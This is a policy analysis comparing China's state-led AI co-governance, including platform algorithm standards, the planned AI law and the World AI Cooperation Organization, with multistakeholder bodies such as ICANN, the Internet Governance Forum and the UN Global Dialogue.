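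Legal scholars also objected to the final text. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan (董慧娟) and Wang Bin (汪彬) (2026) find that the measures define key concepts poorly, leave it unclear whom they regulate, and use a single criterion to identify vulnerable people. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and want providers to take a user's mental condition into account.

### A standard from the platforms

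Industry self-discipline gives companies a more direct part in writing rules. On 24 November 2025 the Internet Society of China, an industry association, published *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), a standard for managing recommendation algorithms on internet platforms. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, proposed the standard and drafted it with Kuaishou, Alibaba, Tongcheng, and the operating companies of Meituan and Didi. No consumer group, union or small firm is listed as a drafter.

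The standard is far more specific than the government's rules. It calls on platforms to set up an algorithm compliance committee under a senior executive and to test new algorithms on a limited group of users before full release. When an algorithm changes substantially, the platform should update its public explanation within two working days of completing any filing or approval. Platforms should also tell users who cannot claim a coupon the real reason, unless it is a trade secret.

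The group standard does not bind platforms by itself. Under China's Standardization Law, an association's members agree to use a group standard, and others may adopt it voluntarily. This one contains no penalties. Some of its content is compulsory anyway because it repeats the law. For example, it calls for an easy way to turn off personalised recommendations, which Article 17 of the 2022 provisions already requires every platform to offer.

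Even in this standard, which companies helped write, platforms' commitments to the government are firmer than their commitments to the public. Chinese standards use 应 ("shall") for requirements and 宜 ("should") for recommendations. Platforms "shall" cooperate with inspections by regulators, but the standard only recommends that they accept third-party assessment, or that they publish the results of an inspection and accept social supervision after a major problem. Surveys of whether users are treated unfairly are also only recommended.

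Gu and Guo had complained a month earlier that codes from industry bodies and academics lack both concrete technical requirements and compulsory force. The standard has concrete technical requirements but no compulsory force. Gu and Guo also found that companies, associations and government mostly work separately on biased algorithms. The standard is a small example of cooperation between them, although it did not include users.

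### Where the policy texts place users

To measure the balance across the whole field, Liu and Yang collected 42 policy texts from January 2017 to April 2024 and coded by hand the issues, parties and policy tools each one covered. The texts included 22 laws and regulations (52 per cent), 9 plans, 6 standards and 5 statements of principle. Of the 115 codes for parties, 37 were for those who manage AI, 34 each for developers and suppliers, and only 10 for users.

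The study concludes that China relies heavily on hard regulation and leaves users outside the core of governance. The evidence for hard regulation is fairly strong, though the search terms included "data" and "network", so the sample includes general data laws as well as texts about AI.

The figure for users covers institutions as well as individuals, because Liu and Yang define users as those who finally apply AI, with examples such as government, finance, medicine and education. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system falls in the same group as a patient. Liu and Yang also count industry associations among the managers, alongside the State Council and regulators. The study therefore can't show how much room the texts give to ordinary people or to industry self-discipline.

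Their proposals address the public more directly. They call for companies to train users and warn them of risks, and they suggest "algorithm user committees" through which people could object to automated decisions. They also consider the right to request an explanation of an algorithm underdeveloped. The CAC had removed a clause on this right from its 2021 draft. A user committee with real power to object would go beyond anything in the Opinions or the binding rules, because it would give people a part in decisions as well as a way to complain.

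### Distributed governance and the planned AI law

Jiang Xiaojuan (江小涓), a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *分布式 AI治理* (2025) for relying less on central rules. She writes that governments and international bodies have agreed on the same principles for almost ten years but put few of them into practice. She also argues that regulators understand particular uses of AI less well than the people involved, that companies have stronger incentives to develop AI than officials have to govern it, and that the technology changes faster than governments can write rules. Her example is the EU's AI Act, which took over three years to pass. ChatGPT, a new kind of system, was released during that time.

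Her alternative is "distributed governance", in which companies, users and technical groups form many small communities around rules they accept, without needing a single rule for everyone. They use technical tools to build trust. Companies join because they need users, worry about their reputation and face competitors that customers can easily switch to.

Jiang's strongest example is Yuanbao, an AI assistant from the internet company Tencent. Early in 2025 its new terms gave Tencent a permanent, irrevocable and free licence over whatever users uploaded or generated. Users protested, and some refused to use it. Between 1 and 5 March, Tencent revised the terms three times and apologised. In those same days it stated that rights in the content belonged to users or other rightful owners, and it turned off by default the programme that used their content for improvements. According to Jiang,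 the government said nothing during the dispute.

The case shows that users can change a company's rules within days, without a regulator. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the offending terms were public, anyone could understand them, and dissatisfied users could switch to another assistant. A courier whose pay depends on a delivery platform's algorithm can't read the algorithm or leave the platform as easily.

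Jiang accepts much of this. She writes that only developers really know how an algorithm works, so she wants the state to require transparency, including data access for public authorities and selected researchers. She argues that voluntary communities cannot punish anyone severely, so the state must also deal with malicious uses, military and national questions, and people who lose their jobs to AI. For tools with both good and bad uses, she prefers heavy punishment of abuse to a ban, and compares them to kitchen knives, which nobody bans just because some people use them as weapons. She wants stricter prevention for high-risk uses such as finance and the military.

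Her proposal is therefore less of a break with Chinese practice than its title suggests. The state would still set the limits and force companies to disclose what they do. But within those limits, companies and users would write some of their own rules, whereas under the 2021 Opinions they mainly carry out or monitor the government's rules.

The planned AI law will partly determine how much room they get. Liu and Yang want legislators to work faster on it and to include criminal liability for data abuse and algorithmic discrimination. They would leave newer fields such as generative AI to supervised trials and industry self-discipline. Jiang's argument about speed is a reason not to write too much technical detail into the law, but a duty of transparency would stay useful as the technology changes. The State Council's Opinions of August 2025 committed the government only to advancing legislation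 for the "healthy development" of AI, without naming a bill or setting a date.

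## Co-governance and Western multistakeholderism, from 2005 to 2026

Chinese firms and users can comment on AI rules, help write voluntary standards and file complaints, but officials decide what the rules require. In a few of the bodies that run the internet, the companies and people affected make the rules themselves. The clearest case is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit that has coordinated the internet's domain names since 1998.

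### How two multistakeholder bodies work

ICANN's policy on generic domain endings such as .com and .shop begins in a working group, often open to any volunteer, which drafts recommendations and collects public comments. A council of two houses then votes on the recommendations. Firms that run or sell domain names hold nearly all the seats in one house, while commercial users and non-commercial groups share the other. If a large enough majority of the council approves, ICANN's board must adopt the policy unless more than two-thirds of the directors find it against the interests of ICANN or its community. The policy then binds the domain-name firms through their contracts with ICANN.

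Governments sit on a committee that advises ICANN's board. The board can reject even the committee's consensus advice by a 60 per cent vote, but it must then seek a compromise with the governments. A dispute over the domain ending .amazon tested these rules. The retailer Amazon applied for it in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected because the Amazon is a region they share. The committee advised against the application in 2013, and the board rejected it in 2014. An independent review panel found in 2017 that the board had not justified its refusal. ICANN let the application go ahead in 2019, after talks with the region's governments had failed.

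The Internet Governance Forum has no such power. The Tunis Agenda, adopted at a UN summit in 2005, asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the Forum, which first met in 2006. Anyone can register and propose a session. The Secretary-General appoints an advisory group from governments, business, civil society and the technical community to arrange the programme. The Agenda gives the Forum no oversight role and makes its work non-binding. The UN General Assembly made the Forum permanent in December 2025.

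A government can therefore support multistakeholder discussion without accepting multistakeholder decision-making. China takes part in both bodies but has long objected to how ICANN allocates authority.

### China's position from 2005

At the time of the Tunis summit, the US Department of Commerce still supervised ICANN's central technical functions under a contract. China and several other governments wanted to replace this with an intergovernmental arrangement, preferably at the UN. The Tunis Agenda accepted their principle, reserving public policy to states and giving all governments an equal role in governing the internet, but it did not create the institution they wanted, and ICANN carried on as before. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Basu (2026) traces China's wariness of the American-led system to the 1990s and argues that Beijing had to accept that system's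 norms and limit its own ambitions abroad.

Xi Jinping set out the Chinese alternative at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in December 2015. He called for a multilateral approach in which governments, international organisations, internet firms, technical communities, civil groups and individuals would all play a part. He rejected decisions made by one party or by a few parties acting together. Non-state groups would contribute within a framework that states had agreed on.

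The US let its contract with ICANN expire in October 2016. This removed China's best argument against the system, that a single state had a special position in it. But the US handed its role to ICANN's own community of firms, engineers, users and governments rather than to the UN, so states as a group gained little.

### The language of the AI initiatives

China took the same position into AI diplomacy. A submission by China (2025) to the UN's commission on science and technology collects its main proposals in Chinese and English. In the earliest, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China welcomed companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals into AI governance alongside governments, and used 多利益攸关方, the standard Chinese translation of "multi-stakeholder". But in the same sentence it called for full respect for differences between countries' policies,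 and elsewhere in the Initiative it supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, from China's annual World AI Conference, offers the public the largest role. It proposes consultations and surveys to "include the public in decision-making on AI". It also encourages companies, research institutes, social organisations and individuals to play their "due roles" in building the governance system. The Chinese wording means roles that match each party's position, close to the "respective roles" of the Tunis Agenda.

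The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025. The English heading of its thirteenth and last part contains the phrase "an inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model". The Chinese heading uses 多方参与, "participation by many parties", instead of the technical term from 2023. The text supports platforms where parties of all kinds participate together. It encourages AI companies from different countries to talk and learn from each other's practice, and it encourages think tanks and forums to keep researchers, developers and government departments in contact. These are all forms of exchange, and the text does not give participants a vote. The eleventh part, on the UN's digital agreements, calls for a "multilateral" system of global digital governance that respects national sovereignty.

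None of these texts contains the domestic term 多元共治. At home the Party speaks of co-building, co-governing and sharing (共建共治共享), while in the 2023 Initiative China proposes consulting, building and sharing together (共商共建共享). The international version has "consulting" (共商) in place of "co-governing" (共治). The two phrases have separate histories, so the difference may not be deliberate, but it fits China's position that no authority stands above a sovereign state. The Party and government can divide work among firms and citizens in China because they have authority over them. They have no such authority over other countries' governments, and don't want anyone else to have it over China's.

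### A world organisation for states

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference where the Action Plan was published. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the organization an "independent intergovernmental international organization".

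Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The only permanent organs are a Council of the member states, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. Any state may apply to join, and the Council approves new members. Two-thirds of the members form a quorum. The Council tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 29 members, 20 would form a quorum, and 14 of them could carry a decision if all 20 voted (Magliveras gives 13). China has no veto under these rules. A state that loses a vote can withdraw after at least a year's notice.

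Magliveras mentions firms only as possible funders. Corporations and individuals may give money if the Council agrees and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. Observer status is open to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Companies, universities and civil groups therefore have neither membership nor observer status. The Council can create working groups, which might include outside engineers or scholars, but only if the members invited them.

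The organisation is thus much narrower than the "inclusive governance platforms" of the Action Plan. China does run events of that kind, such as the World AI Conference that opened the day after the signing, where officials expected more than 1,400 guests and over 140 forums. Companies and researchers can argue freely with officials there, but the conference has no authority over the organisation.

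Membership had grown to 37 by August, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to SESEC. Basu had written in May that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing proposed, but the signing made that judgement out of date. India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* points out that India stayed out, although it is a founding member of the BRICS group, in which China hopes to promote the organisation. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports from a Foreign Ministry briefing that the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement in November. The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, so the organisation could begin work with very few full members.

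### Seats for others at the UN

Ten days before the Shanghai signing, the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), it was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states beside business, civil society, academia and the technical community. States kept control of its structure. The General Assembly created the Dialogue by resolution, and the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Two days of meetings covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight, and a plenary for all the groups followed.

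Scholars also had a defined role. A separate 40-member scientific panel presented its first report, which the Dialogue used as shared evidence. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its work.

The more than 1,500 written submissions to the six-month consultation before the meeting give some indication of what non-government groups add. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building also comes first in SESEC's list of the new Shanghai organisation's priorities. An organisation made up only of governments is likely to choose what governments want most, even if no single member controls it. But the submissions came from people who chose to write, so they can't show what the wider public would rank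 first.

A seat at the Dialogue gives states and other participants much less power than a vote at ICANN. The Dialogue produces no binding rules, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Some participants in a later Brookings discussion found the Geneva talks abstract, while others saw them as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance.

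### The models on five questions

The table separates China's domestic rules from its international organisation.

| Question | Co-governance within China | World AI Cooperation Organization | ICANN | Internet Governance Forum and UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the participants? | Agencies name the kinds of party; the rules rarely specify who represents them | States apply and the Council approves | Stakeholder groups choose their own; a committee picks half the board | Forum: anyone can register. Dialogue: all UN states, with other groups beside them |
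| Who sets the agenda? | Party leaders and agencies | Member states, under the agreement | The names council, the board or an advisory committee can start a policy review | Forum: a mixed advisory group. Dialogue: the General Assembly and two state co-chairs |
| Who decides? | Agencies | Member states | The council and the board | Nobody makes binding decisions |
| Can a participant refuse or oppose? | Firms and users can comment, but must obey the final rule | States can vote no or leave; firms and civil groups have no vote | Members can vote no or seek independent review; contracted firms must obey final policy | Anyone admitted can object, but there is no decision to block |
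| Who answers for failure? | Mainly firms, through penalties | The Council, to its member states | The board, whose directors the community can remove | Nobody in particular |

The last two rows contain the strongest evidence for critics of co-governance. A Chinese platform can in principle sue over a penalty, but China's Administrative Litigation Law does not let it ask the court to review a ministry-level regulation such as the 2019 content rules. Those rules also state no penalty for regulators. Firms and users therefore have little of the power despite carrying much of the duty.

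Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 extends the criticism to diplomacy in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Slovak institute CEIAS. Caster argues that China works with the UN selectively, favouring the more state-centred parts of the UN's digital agreements over the Internet Governance Forum and the review of the 2005 summit. The World AI Cooperation Organization could then make Chinese practice seem normal by training officials, setting standards and building networks, without having to replace any existing body.

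Veronika Blablová, writing in the same collection, doubts that setting norms is the organisation's main purpose. She sees it mostly as a way to bring together aid and cooperation that China already offers country by country. If she is right, the absence of civil groups matters less for the world's AI rules, at least for now, but it would still matter to people in the receiving countries. Software that helps police identify people needs a great deal of outside scrutiny, even if a training course for officials or a weather-warning system may need little.

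### What defenders say

Speed is the simplest argument for letting the state decide. ICANN's names council began work on a policy for new generic top-level domains in December 2005, and applications opened in January 2012. The CAC's rules on human-like AI took effect less than seven months after the draft came out. The tasks differ, since ICANN was creating a worldwide market and the CAC was regulating one kind of service in one country, but six years is a long time to wait for any rule about AI. It is harder to tell whether the quicker process produces good rules, and quick decisions are dangerous where nobody outside government can stop a bad one.

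Defenders of co-governance also value clear responsibility. When a companion chatbot harms a child in China, the regulator knows which company to summon. An open forum can spread responsibility so widely that nobody is responsible. ICANN avoids this problem because it has contracts, a board and a review procedure, which the Internet Governance Forum lacks.

Equality among states is the strongest of the three arguments internationally. In 2005 one government supervised a resource that every country used. AI is also concentrated. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres telling the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by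 a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A state such as Laos has little hope of influencing an American laboratory directly, but it has one vote in the Shanghai Council, the same as China.

China keeps its advantage as host, main sponsor and supplier of technology even though members have equal votes. Magliveras calls the organisation multilateral in form, but a project that one state designed and has so far carried out. Equality among governments also doesn't give their citizens an equal say, so a dissident gains no influence when their government joins.

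A post on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog gives another argument for state-led governance. It proposes a treaty body, analogous to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. A discussion forum could not do this work, because inspectors need legal powers that only governments can grant. The organisation that China founded is based on a treaty, but the functions Magliveras lists for it do not include inspection.

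### Corporate power and self-appointed representatives

Power is also unequal in multistakeholderism. At ICANN, the firms that a policy will bind dominate one house of the council, and commercial interests have half the elected seats in the other. Non-commercial groups can argue their case and sometimes block a policy, but businesses have more seats and more paid staff to fill them. Basu, who is critical of Beijing, accepts that the United States shaped the liberal internet order partly to benefit Western companies. Brazil and Peru saw the .amazon decision as an example of this.

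The newest AI bodies may give business still more influence. In June 2026 France invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with G7 leaders. In July the UN's telecommunication agency helped launch an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues say it brings together heads of state, UN agency heads and industry executives, including the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon. Their description does not include civil society.

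Representation is the other weak point. Nobody elected the charities and experts who speak for civil society at the Internet Governance Forum. Attending takes time, travel money and usually good English, so a well-funded group in Geneva can take part far more easily than a farmers' union in Zambia.

Defenders reply that these participants don't claim a mandate from whole populations. They bring knowledge and objections that officials lack, and others can judge their arguments without knowing how many people agree with them. Many governments in the UN did not win a free election either. Defenders add that companies lobby governments whether or not a forum gives them a seat, and that open meetings at least let opponents hear and answer them. This reply works well for the Forum, which only holds discussions, but less well for ICANN, where it matters a great deal who chose the representatives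 because they vote on binding policy.

### Is the contrast overdrawn?

People who contrast co-governance with multistakeholderism often compare a way of running one country with a way of running a shared global network. Western governments seldom let companies and charities vote on domestic laws, and they don't always welcome them into treaty talks. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is an agreement among states and the European Union. In January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that the United States had got civil society groups excluded from its drafting group, though they could still attend plenary meetings. The Shanghai organisation looks less unusual when compared with that treaty than with ICANN.

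China also looks closer to Europe when the comparison is between domestic regulation in each. Ling and Ma (2025) group China with the United Kingdom as "partner-type" regulators of AI. The label fits part of what both governments do. Britain has relied on existing regulators and on voluntary model testing with developers. Chinese agencies draft standards with platforms and often call a company in for talks before they punish it. However, because the label is based on how regulators deal with firms, it is little help in comparing what happens when a firm or a citizen wants to challenge the regulator.

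The European Union resembles China in a different way, through the duties it puts on platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Industry codes add detail to the legal duties. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, with comments from about a thousand participants, and published it in July 2025. Meta refused to sign the code, but the AI Act still binds the company. Chinese platforms are also formally free to ignore the Internet Society of China's standard on recommendation algorithms.

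The two systems differ more in what people can do after a decision. A European user whose post is removed has a right to reasons, an internal appeal and a hearing before an outside dispute body, while the 2019 Chinese rules contain no appeal procedure. Companies in the EU can also sue the regulator. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on supervisory fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, could not have brought an equivalent challenge to a CAC regulation in China.
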